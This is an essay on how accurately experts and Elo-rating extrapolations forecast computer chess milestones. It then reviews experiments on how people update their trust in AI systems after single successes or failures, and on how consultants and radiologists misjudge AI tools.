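Deep Blue won its match in 1997. The curve was three years early and the experts' median was three years late, so on this evidence the ratings did not beat the experts as a group. The curve has a small advantage because Levy drew it eleven years before the match, while the experts answered only eight years before, when Deep Thought had already beaten a grandmaster. Three of the five answers Whitley listed were also within three years of the match, but the other two, Levy's and Cahlander's, were far off.

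But the tie depends on what counts as defeating the champion, which people in the Usenet discussion were already arguing about. If winning one game is enough, it happened in February 1996. Whitley took the question to mean that the computer had to be clearly superior, and by that standard 1997 may be too early. Deep Blue won that year's match by a single point and never played again. Programs on ordinary computers only drew matches with Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002 and 2003, before Kramnik lost 2–4 to Deep Fritz in 2006.

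| Forecast | Year given | If one game counts (1996) | If one match counts (1997) | If it takes clear superiority (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's curve, 1986 | 1994 | 2 years early | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Survey median, 1989 | 2000 | 4 years late | 3 years late | 6 years early |
| Survey mean, 1989 | 2005 | 9 years late | 8 years late | 1 year early |
| Levy's own answer, 1989 | 2014 | 18 years late | 17 years late | 8 years late |

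The last column is the most debatable, because the programs of 2002 and 2003 did not have Deep Blue's special chips. A reader who prefers that definition could still use these figures to argue that the experts' mean was much more accurate than the curve. It is safer to conclude that both methods came within about a decade of any reasonable date, while Simon and Newell and the people who said "never" did not.

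Levy's own answer is the odd one. In 1989, three years after his curve pointed to 1994, he put the event in 2014. His success at using long plans to beat programs may have made the curve hard to believe, and he had not yet lost to Deep Thought. His statements also come close to a swing between dismissal and awe. In 1973 he considered an electronic champion science fiction. In July 1978 he told the German weekly Die Zeit that within ten years a program might beat the world champion, "even Bobby Fischer" (reprinted in *1978*, Friedel 2019). But "might" is weaker than a best guess, so he may have changed his mind less between 1978 and 1989 than it appears. Early in 1996 he told Popular Science that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to, and that he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won that match but lost the first game.

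### Isolated passed pawns

Robert Hyatt, one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in Edmonton. When Whitley asked in March 1993 whether he had changed his mind, Hyatt said he now suspected that it would happen between 2010 and 2020. Deep Blue won four years later, so Hyatt, despite his long experience with the problem, had moved his forecast at least ten years in the wrong direction.

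Hyatt explained why using the isolated passed pawn, which had puzzled him for a couple of years. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it, on its own file or a neighbouring one, to stop it from advancing and becoming a queen. An isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file to protect it. A pawn that is both can win the game, or it can tie down the pieces guarding it until it is captured. Which of these happens depends on how quickly each side can bring its pieces to the right squares, and that can take more moves than a program can search ahead. Hyatt could usually tell the two cases apart himself.

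At a tournament two weeks earlier, his program had created such a pawn from a solid position and evaluated it very highly. It then got so tied up defending the pawn that it was lucky to draw. He also described a program with a large bonus for rooks on the seventh rank, where they usually attack pawns. He called it a case of "good rule, wrong circumstance" when the program kept a rook there even though no pawns were left to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere.

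Hyatt was right about the weakness, but he wrongly assumed that programs had to overcome it before they could beat Kasparov, who he thought could survive their tactics. A program that misjudges some pawns can still win if it gains more elsewhere than those mistakes lose it.

Hyatt based his forecast on the pawn problem, but his own rating figures pointed to an earlier date. Two days later, in the same discussion, he wrote that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best programs. Over the forty years before the late 1990s, the best programs gained about 40 points a year and the best people about 2, so the gap closed by about 38 points a year. At that rate, programs would have caught Kasparov between 1998 and 2001. The exact rate is partly hindsight, but even at half that rate they would have caught him between about 2003 and 2009, before Hyatt's range began.

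Kasparov relied even more on what he knew of machines' limits. Hsu and colleagues report that in January 1988, when asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied, "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Kasparov then accepted that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

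### Steady ratings and sudden defeats

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has published one of the longest records of chess programs' strength. The association runs thousands of games between programs at tournament speed on standard hardware and computes Elo ratings from the results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, using figures copied from Wikipedia. It found that the trend was close to a straight line, with no jump equal to ten years of progress at the usual rate.

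The largest irregularity came in 2008, when the top rating rose by about four years' worth of extra progress. Some of the rise came from faster hardware, because the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a much faster one with eight times the memory. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. It must account for part of the rise, because two other rating lists also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the jumps on the other lists. Even in a record this regular, a change in how the testers ran the programs could look like a large gain in ability.

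Steady progress can still feel sudden to a human opponent, because the expected score changes fastest when the players are evenly matched. Suppose a program starts 400 rating points behind a player and gains 40 a year. By the Elo formula, its expected score would be 0.09 points a game at first, 0.24 after five years, 0.50 after ten and 0.76 after fifteen. Between years five and fifteen, it would go from losing most of its games to winning most of them.

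Levy's results fit this pattern. His score in Toronto corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points. If the programs gained 40 points a year, he would have trailed by about 290 eleven years later, with an expected score of less than one point from four games. He scored none, which steady improvement can explain without a sudden jump in the programs' strength.

The Swedish rating list could not have predicted Deep Blue's 1997 win by itself. Deep Blue was never on the list, and programs' ratings from playing each other are not directly comparable with people's ratings from playing each other. To predict the year when programs would overtake the best human players, a forecaster needed results from games between programs and people, and there were never many of those at the highest level.

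### How far the lesson carries

People remember Levy's curve because it came close. Other extrapolations did not, so its success doesn't show that forecasters should ignore experts and extend the line. In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues extrapolated from speed instead of time. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, and they planned a machine that would examine a billion, or about 1,330 times as many. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, and 6⁴ is 1,296, so the new machine would search four plies deeper. At 200 rating points a ply, it would gain 800 points and reach 3400, which was 500 above Kasparov's record. They thought it could prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992".

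The machine that won in 1997 came five years later than that and ran at a fifth of the planned speed. By the same arithmetic, it should still have been about 300 rating points stronger than Kasparov and scored about five out of six, but it scored 3½. Six games are too few to refute the rule, but the result suggests that extra search depth helped less against the world champion than it had against weaker opponents.

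Other confident forecasts from those years have been forgotten. Keene (1989) reported in *Computer slayer* that Berliner expected computers to outplay the champion within four years. In the Usenet discussion, the programmer Steven Edwards described a bet he had made in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He won with about a year to spare, then bet his winnings that a program would be world champion by the end of 1995. He lost the second bet by a little over a year.

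Chess was also unusually easy to measure. Players had agreed on a single score before computers began playing, and the goal of beating one particular person stayed almost fixed for decades. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to do a lawyer's job has no comparable score to extrapolate and would first have to decide what the job includes.

Even in chess, a rating can hide a weakness, because it averages a player's results against different opponents. Before the 1978 match, Die Zeit gave Levy a rating of 2325 and Chess 4.6, the predecessor of the program he faced, 2270. With those ratings, Levy could expect about 2.9 points from five games, so his score of 3½ was unremarkable. But Levy thought the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was, because he could avoid the tactical fights in which it had beaten other people. In February 1990, Deep Thought, which had a grandmaster's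 rating of 2552, played an exhibition game against the former world champion Anatoly Karpov. It made about fifty good moves, then blundered and lost from a clearly drawn position.

Such weaknesses mattered less in chess as programs improved. In a March 1989 column, Keene took comfort from Michie's argument that computers might still be vulnerable to the "computer-hostile" style Levy had pioneered. Nine months later, Deep Thought beat Levy in all four games.

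Weaknesses in Go programs lasted longer than most people expected. Years after AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were far stronger than any person, researchers searched for ways to beat them. They found unusual styles of play that repeatedly defeated the programs but that a competent amateur could handle. The unusual player beats the program, the program beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the unusual player. Elo gives each player a single number and always favours the higher one, so it must get at least one of these results wrong. The programs' ratings were accurate for the opponents they had met. Extending those ratings would have correctly predicted when programs would overtake the best professionals, but not that such a program could lose to a player whom an amateur could beat.

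## Why does one success or failure change people's minds so much?

Chess experts sometimes inferred a program's general level of ability from a single move and expected everything else about the program to match. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) develop this habit into a theory of how people learn about AI. They propose that people judge an AI system roughly as they would judge a person, so a failure on an easy task or a success on a hard one seems especially informative. Their experiments mostly support the theory. Other research supports parts of it, but one careful experiment failed to find an effect that the theory seems to predict.

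### One ability and a human scale of difficulty

The first of the theory's two parts is the ability model, which assumes that a person's chance of success depends only on a single level of ability and the task's difficulty. In this model, a more able person is more likely to succeed at every task, and a harder task lowers everyone's chances. Designers of school tests use such models, known as item response theory, to estimate a pupil's proficiency from their answers. The Elo formula has the same form, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

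The ability model implies that some results are more informative than others. Almost everyone passes an easy task, so passing one is weak evidence, but failing one suggests low ability. Failing a hard task is unremarkable, while passing one suggests high ability.

The second part is human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the AI. A teacher knows roughly which problems pupils get wrong, but someone new to a chatbot doesn't know which problems it gets wrong and may judge by human difficulty instead. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI), where λ ranges from 0, if the person ignores human difficulty, to 1, if the person relies on it alone. They derive this formula by supposing that people start from human difficulty and adjust it using a vague impression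 of what is difficult for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the closer λ is to 1.

A person could accept one part without the other, for example by believing that a system has a single level of ability but that its scale of difficulty is nothing like the human one. The distinction matters because the evidence is better for one part than for the other.

### Two observers, three results

Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the probability that it is strong is 0.5. The observer believes that a strong system passes 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and that a weak system passes 80% and 10%. (The Elo formula would give nearly these rates if the strong system were about 440 points better than the weak one and the hard tasks were about 610 points harder than the easy ones.)

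The system now passes a hard task. A strong system does this 60% of the time and a weak one 10%, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds that the system is strong start at 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, they are multiplied by the likelihood ratio and become 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. Next the system fails an easy task. A strong system does this 2% of the time and a weak one 20%, so the ratio is 0.1 and the odds drop to 0.6 to 1. Another success on a hard task multiplies the odds by 6 again, raising them to 3.6 to 1.

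A second observer starts from the same belief but thinks that how hard a task is for humans doesn't affect a system's chance of passing it. This observer expects a strong system to pass 80% of tasks of any kind and a weak one 60%.

| Result | Ratio if human difficulty matters | Belief that the system is strong | Ratio if it does not | Belief that the system is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
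| Passes a hard task | 0.60/0.10 = 6 | 0.86 | 0.80/0.60 = 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Fails an easy task | 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Passes a hard task | 0.60/0.10 = 6 | 0.78 | 0.80/0.60 = 1.33 | 0.47 |

Both observers apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same three results. The first swings from confidence to doubt and back because of the success rates he assumes. If human difficulty predicts where the system fails, these swings are justified.

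If it doesn't, his conclusion will depend on which tasks he happens to see. If a system passes eight tasks out of ten at every level of human difficulty, an observer who uses the first set of rates will end up 5% sure that the system is strong if he sees only easy tasks, and more than 99.99% sure if he sees only hard ones. The observer who ignores human difficulty will be 71% sure in both cases. A mathematician who tries a system only on research problems and a clerk who tries it only on simple sums could therefore reach opposite opinions, even though it did equally well for both.

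The example may also help explain why puzzled chess experts suspected bugs and cheating. Under the first set of rates, a hard success followed by an easy failure has only a 1.2% chance of occurring if the system is strong and 2% if it is weak, compared with 16% and 24% under the second set. An observer who thinks he has seen something so unlikely under either hypothesis has some reason to doubt both and look for a third. Kasparov suspected human intervention after the machine found 37.Be4 but missed a draw.

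### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

Dreyfuss and Raux wanted to test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, so they needed tasks where human difficulty was a poor guide to AI performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. About forty adults, on average, attempted each problem, and the researchers measured its difficulty by the share who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. Human difficulty had almost no relation to which problems ChatGPT missed, since it failed about one in five whether people found them easy or hard.

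Online participants earned money for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted whether a randomly chosen person had solved each problem, and another group of 911 predicted whether ChatGPT had. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions never mentioned difficulty. Each participant tried ten problems and gave each prediction as a percentage chance.

Participants' predictions of ChatGPT's success rate fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate hardly changed. They therefore overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. When the share of people failing a problem was ten percentage points higher, predicted success was about 3 points lower for ChatGPT and nearly 7 points lower for a person.

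That difference could mean that participants projected only partially, or that they thought machines were good at maths. People expect difficulty to matter less when they have a high opinion of the solver's ability. The second explanation seems to account for at least part of the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, difficulty affected predictions for people about as much as it affected predictions for ChatGPT.

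The experiment also measured how one result changed a prediction. Participants predicted how a solver would do on a hard problem, saw whether the same solver had got a different problem right, and then predicted again. This second problem was either very easy or very hard. Consistent with the theory, a success raised expectations more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy.

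For ChatGPT, though, difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. Each extra point of difficulty changed the revision by 0.164 percentage points after a success and by 0.076 after a failure. By these figures, success on a hard task raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one, but failure on an easy task lowered it by only about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. So the experiment supports the theory's explanation of awe better than its explanation of dismissal.

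Dreyfuss and Raux offer two possible reasons. Failures on easy and hard problems may differ less as evidence of ability than successes on easy and hard problems do. Participants may also have reasoned directly from one problem to similar ones. They always had to predict the result on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one suggested low ability but was less relevant to the prediction.

The ChatGPT model in this experiment is now more than three years old, so its scores don't describe current systems. The finding is about the people who made the predictions, who were members of the public. It is therefore not direct evidence about experts, although the chess cases suggest that experts can reason the same way.

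Projection may still be reasonable despite this finding. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether it is an error. A typical user knows very little about how an AI system works, and human performance is a familiar starting point. Someone who ignored human performance and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the mistakes that projection causes, but might take much longer to find out what the system is good for.

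### Why the theory predicts all or nothing

Under full projection, experience may not correct these mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux imagine a firm with two kinds of task, one easy for people and one hard. The firm can give each kind to its staff or to an AI system. It knows how well the staff do, but it sees the AI's results only on tasks it gives the AI. In their model, an arrangement can last if it is the best choice given what the firm believes about the AI's ability, and if that belief is the one that best fits the results the arrangement produces. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

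Because the firm judges ability on a single scale, it cannot keep using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable. If the firm gives the AI the hard tasks and the AI does better than the staff, the firm expects it to be better at the easy tasks too and hands those over. If the AI does worse, the firm concludes that it has less ability than the staff and takes the hard tasks back. The firm can always keep avoiding the AI, because it then sees no results that could contradict its low opinion. It can keep using the AI for everything if the AI's combined results on the two kinds of task are good enough.

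The success rates in the researchers' next experiment show how a firm could keep believing something false. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Suppose a firm tries the AI on equal numbers of each and assumes that success rates follow an Elo curve. The best-fitting level of ability is then the one that gives the correct overall success rate of 66%. Because its staff average only about 50%, the firm decides that the AI is more able and expects it to beat them at both kinds, solving about 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. The firm keeps seeing the AI solve only 66% of the easy problems, but it doesn't change its estimate, because no single level of ability could produce 66% on both kinds and this one comes closest.

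In the experiment, participants chose between a person and the AI 60 times, 30 for each kind of problem. After each choice, they learned whether their pick had succeeded and earned three cents if it had. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the instructions presented the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 read about a "black box" with no human references. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the humanlike version to encourage projection.

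At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% divided the work correctly, compared with 73% in the black-box group. By the end, the black-box group no longer used the AI's success on one kind of problem to predict how it would do on the other.

These results fit the theory's prediction about framing, but full projection does not describe everyone. It predicts that nobody would settle on dividing the work, yet more than half of the Morgan group did. Chance probably misled some of those who chose wrongly. A participant who gave half of the 30 easy problems to the AI and half to people would have seen the AI do better about one time in six. The mistake also made little difference, since giving the AI all 20 of the final problems would have produced about 13 correct answers on average instead of 14. But luck and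 low stakes affected both groups equally, so they don't explain why the Morgan group made the mistake more often.

The black-box description also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, which might have produced the difference without any change in projection. The difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for those expectations. The improvement in correct choices is less certain because it did not appear in an earlier, larger sample, in which many participants misjudged which problems people found hard. The researchers then labelled the two kinds of problem "grade school" and "high school" and reran the experiment.

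### The wrong answer about a car seat

People may also project onto AI their sense of which mistakes are understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a user's question with a stock of questions whose answers people have already checked, and displays the answer to the closest match instead of writing its own. Its typical error is therefore to give a sound answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

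Some of these errors look more sensible than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install one and a recommendation for baby food are equally useless, but the first is understandable and the second looks absurd. The researchers picked five pairs of answers from real conversations. The answers in each pair responded to the same question and were equally unhelpful, but one was much more reasonable than the other. Parents had rated how useful each answer was and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way.

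The researchers then showed five conversations to each of 905 people who were expecting or raising children. Everyone saw the same three successes, followed by either two reasonable failures or two unreasonable ones. Confidence in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% further. Participants could then take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Among those who had seen reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones.

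Over the following three weeks, 3.3% of one group and 1.3% of the other used Dewey. That is about 15 people against 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the effects on trust and on the choice of link, which suggest that two equally useless answers can damage a system's reputation to very different degrees. A person who gave the baby-food answer would seem seriously confused, but Dewey gave it because the software measured the similarity between questions differently from the way people would. Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful.

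### How far one answer spreads

One success or failure usually doesn't change what people expect of a model on every other question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. When the researchers paired questions at random, most participants kept their original estimate. To study the exceptions, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change someone's mind, and used it to choose more of them. The final dataset had 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 kinds of task.

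The ability model can explain these examples if people think of a few broad abilities instead of one. A wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change beliefs about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy doesn't change beliefs about arithmetic. A correct answer to a basic question about colour does little to improve a model's reputation in advanced chemistry, while a wrong one can hurt it. Overall, BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change a person's belief about another question 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right one. This is consistent with the prediction study, in which difficulty mattered more after successes, because Vafa and colleagues measured how often beliefs changed at all, while Dreyfuss and Raux measured how much the change depended on difficulty.

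Generalising from related questions can still go badly wrong. Llama-2, an open language model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after some players swapped places. People who saw this expected it to solve another puzzle with nearly the same wording, but it failed. Such surprises can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else, and its users learn to ask it only for arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users see the advanced work, conclude that it can do all of mathematics, and get wrong answers to questions that users of the first model never ask.

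They looked for this effect in eight language models, using BERT to stand in for human users. GPT-4, the most capable model, matched expectations best for users willing to rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence. The gaps at the 99% level were tiny (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the leader, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the models are old. These scores are therefore weaker support than the reasoning for the idea that a more capable system can earn too much trust.

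*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined more directly whether people think of an AI system as having one ability or several. The researchers gave 203 online workers 16 sets of trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models that scored close to the human partners on each topic. Two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after every set.

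The workers noticed that partners were better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations among these partners were similar for both. Feedback did not remove this expectation. At first, workers with a low-scoring AI partner underestimated it on maths and video games. When its overall results disappointed them, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. These results don't show how closely AI systems' scores on different tasks correlate in general.

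This is good evidence for something like the ability model, but the same study is harder to reconcile with projection. When workers judged another person, the statistical model that best fit their estimates assumed that they relied on their own sense of which questions were hard. For judgments of an AI, a model that assumed they judged it separately from themselves fit better. The difference was slight, and a worker's own sense of difficulty is not the same as difficulty for people in general. Still, the result suggests that people may see an AI as having one general ability without relying heavily on their own experience of the tasks.

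In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten tasks of each kind, saw whether the assistant was right each time, and estimated its chance of being right on the next. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required given their starting beliefs. They also carried opinions from one kind of task to another. If they rated the assistant ten points higher at the end of one kind of task, they rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each kind of task as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict, since all the work came from what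 looked like the same assistant.

Their result appears to contradict the idea that single results change minds too much, but people can misinterpret a result even when they react cautiously to what they think it means. Suppose the first observer in the worked example moved his belief only half as far as Bayes' rule requires at each step. His belief would go from 0.50 to 0.68, then to 0.43 and 0.62. These changes are smaller than before, but his belief would still cross 0.50 twice.

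### Do foolish errors really do more damage?

The idea that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust is older than chatbots. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an automated aid. Participants whose aid made mistakes on easy cases trusted it less than those whose aid made mistakes only on difficult cases, and they disagreed with it more often on difficult cases.

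Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a broader pattern, which they named algorithm aversion. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that in their experiments, people were especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The ability model cannot explain this by itself, because someone who judged both forecasters on one scale would choose the one with the better record. People may start out expecting more of machines. In the prediction study by Dreyfuss and Raux, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those about people, and a single error is enough to disappoint someone who expected perfection.

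Errors on easy tasks may also lower people's opinion of a system more because they are easier to notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed participants the output of imaginary programs that sorted sentences by topic. Three of the programs were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that nobody could sort with confidence. Participants thought the program with easy errors was the least accurate and the one with impossible errors the most accurate. They could have reached this verdict without assuming anything about how ability works, because a person who doesn't know how to sort a sentence can't tell that a program has sorted it wrongly. This doesn't explain the results of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments on maths problems, because their participants learned whether each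 answer was correct.

The main contrary result comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). Its 577 American adult participants each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, some in a simple line and some with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. They got to use it only if their bid was at least as high as a randomly chosen price, and they paid that price rather than their bid, which gave them a reason to bid what the chance was worth to them.

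More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were easy or hard made little difference. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result. They had also expected the gap to be wider after several errors, but it was not.

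The researchers in the bidding study chose a sample size that would probably detect a difference of about five cents, so the study could have missed a smaller one. In the prediction study, an easy failure lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard failure. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth about 2.5 cents. The bids are about as consistent with an effect of that size as with no effect, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

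The gap between easy and hard tasks was probably also smaller than in Dreyfuss and Raux, who compared failures on problems that about 9% of people got wrong with failures on problems that 77% got wrong. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most adults could draw either. To many participants, failing on the complex diagrams may have looked nearly as bad as failing on the simple ones.

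The most important difference is that everyone in the diagram study saw the same ten tasks, so those who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Under the ability model, these hard successes make up for the easy failures. Suppose that five of the ten tasks are easy and five are hard, with the success rates from the worked example. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 that the system is strong, then sees three easy failures and seven successes, ends at 0.92. If the three failures are on hard tasks instead, the observer ends at 0.90. If the curve had exactly the Elo form, the two beliefs would be equal, because only the number of successes matters once the set of tasks is fixed. Someone who followed the ability model would therefore have bid about the same in both cases.

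If this is right, the result counts against the idea Anthis and colleagues had in mind, that people avoid a system because its pattern of errors is unlike a person's and so seems unpredictable. The result does not refute the claim that one easy failure, seen alone, looks worse than one hard failure. Participants could work out the pattern fairly easily because the tasks came in rough order of difficulty, the errors were bunched at one end, and a summary of the results followed. The researchers suggest that people may accept a strange pattern as long as they can see clearly what it is. Someone who reads about a single foolish error in the news does not see the other nine results that would show the pattern.

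The bids may also not have captured a change in opinion. In questionnaires before and after the task, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be to them, and easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard ones did (*p* = 0.036). This evidence is weak because the difference was small and this was only one of several measures. A plausible explanation is that people who thought less of AI in general still based their bids on what they had seen this tool do.

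Familiarity with AI may matter too. Among participants who said they rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. Participants who followed the subject more regularly showed no such difference. The researchers found this while exploring the data, and it appeared only after five errors, so another study would need to confirm it. If it holds up, people who have often heard that AI can fail at simple things may no longer be surprised when it does.

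## Do professionals know where AI will fail?

Most of the experiments on projection tested members of the public without expertise in the tasks. Professionals can recognise a bad answer and may also sense which parts of their job AI will get wrong. Experiments with consultants, radiologists and programmers suggest that these advantages often don't prevent misjudgments. Some consultants relied on an AI tool when they shouldn't have. Radiologists gave too little weight to a tool that was more accurate than most of them, and programmers believed a tool was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

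### Consultants inside and outside the frontier

For their 2023 experiment on the jagged frontier, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 early-career consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with an overview of how to prompt it.

About half of the consultants got tasks the researchers had placed inside the frontier. These were 18 questions about developing a new shoe, starting with ideas for a neglected market or sport and ending with an outline for a 2,500-word article. The other consultants got a task outside the frontier. The researchers adapted the kind of business case the firm uses in job interviews so that consultants would do well but GPT-4 would go wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and materials. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet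 seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Inside: quality of answers, compared with no AI | – | +30% | +34% |
| Outside: correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Outside: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
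| Outside: how well argued (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On tasks inside the frontier, AI helped on every measure, and consultants who had access to it completed 12% more of the questions. Design students with experience in footwear later regraded the answers without knowing who had used AI, and their grades showed an even larger gain in quality.

On the case outside the frontier, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points on average. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer, and most could have solved the case without it. The graders who judged the arguments did not know the right answer, and they gave AI users higher marks even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager reading these reports could not have identified the wrong recommendations by how well they were argued.

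The consultants with AI also spent less time on the case. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* presents a theoretical model of this behaviour, in which workers who overrate a tool put in too little effort of their own. Over some range, a more capable tool can then worsen the combined results of worker and tool. The group with the prompting overview had the fewest correct answers, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.1). If the difference is real, the overview may have increased the consultants' trust in GPT-4 without teaching them where it was weak.

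None of this shows how often consultants misjudge AI in their ordinary work, because the researchers used only one task outside the frontier and designed it so that GPT-4 would fail. They also tested a 2023 model, and the experiment was more than two years old when *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 (Harvard, 2026). The researchers accept in the published article that a new model can bring any given task inside the frontier.

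In a later experiment, Harvard Business School researchers gave 78 workers AI help with tasks outside their expertise, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The AI helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but when they carried out the work, people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts in it. The experts may have done better because of their own skill, not because they understood the AI. *The Scaling Paradox* cites another later experiment, by Merali, in which better language models raised productivity less in work with many steps than in self-contained analysis. Neither experiment repeated the brand case with a newer model, so the 19-point fall remains a finding about GPT-4.

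### Radiologists with a better adviser

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a different mistake. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. In some cases the radiologists saw only the image. In others they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probability for each possible condition, or both. The system was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

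A radiologist who simply copied the AI would therefore usually have been more accurate, but seeing its predictions did not raise average accuracy, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. The clinical history improved diagnoses, so the radiologists could use information that the AI lacked.

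Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing benefit to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than it deserved, and they treated its reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a condition has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the probability to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and the AI also gives 75%. If the two readings were independent, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. But if both rest entirely on the same shadow, the AI has added nothing and the probability is still 75%. A radiologist who makes both errors might count the AI's evidence at half strength, multiply 3 by the square root of 3, and arrive at 84%, which is still too high because the AI's reading added no new evidence.

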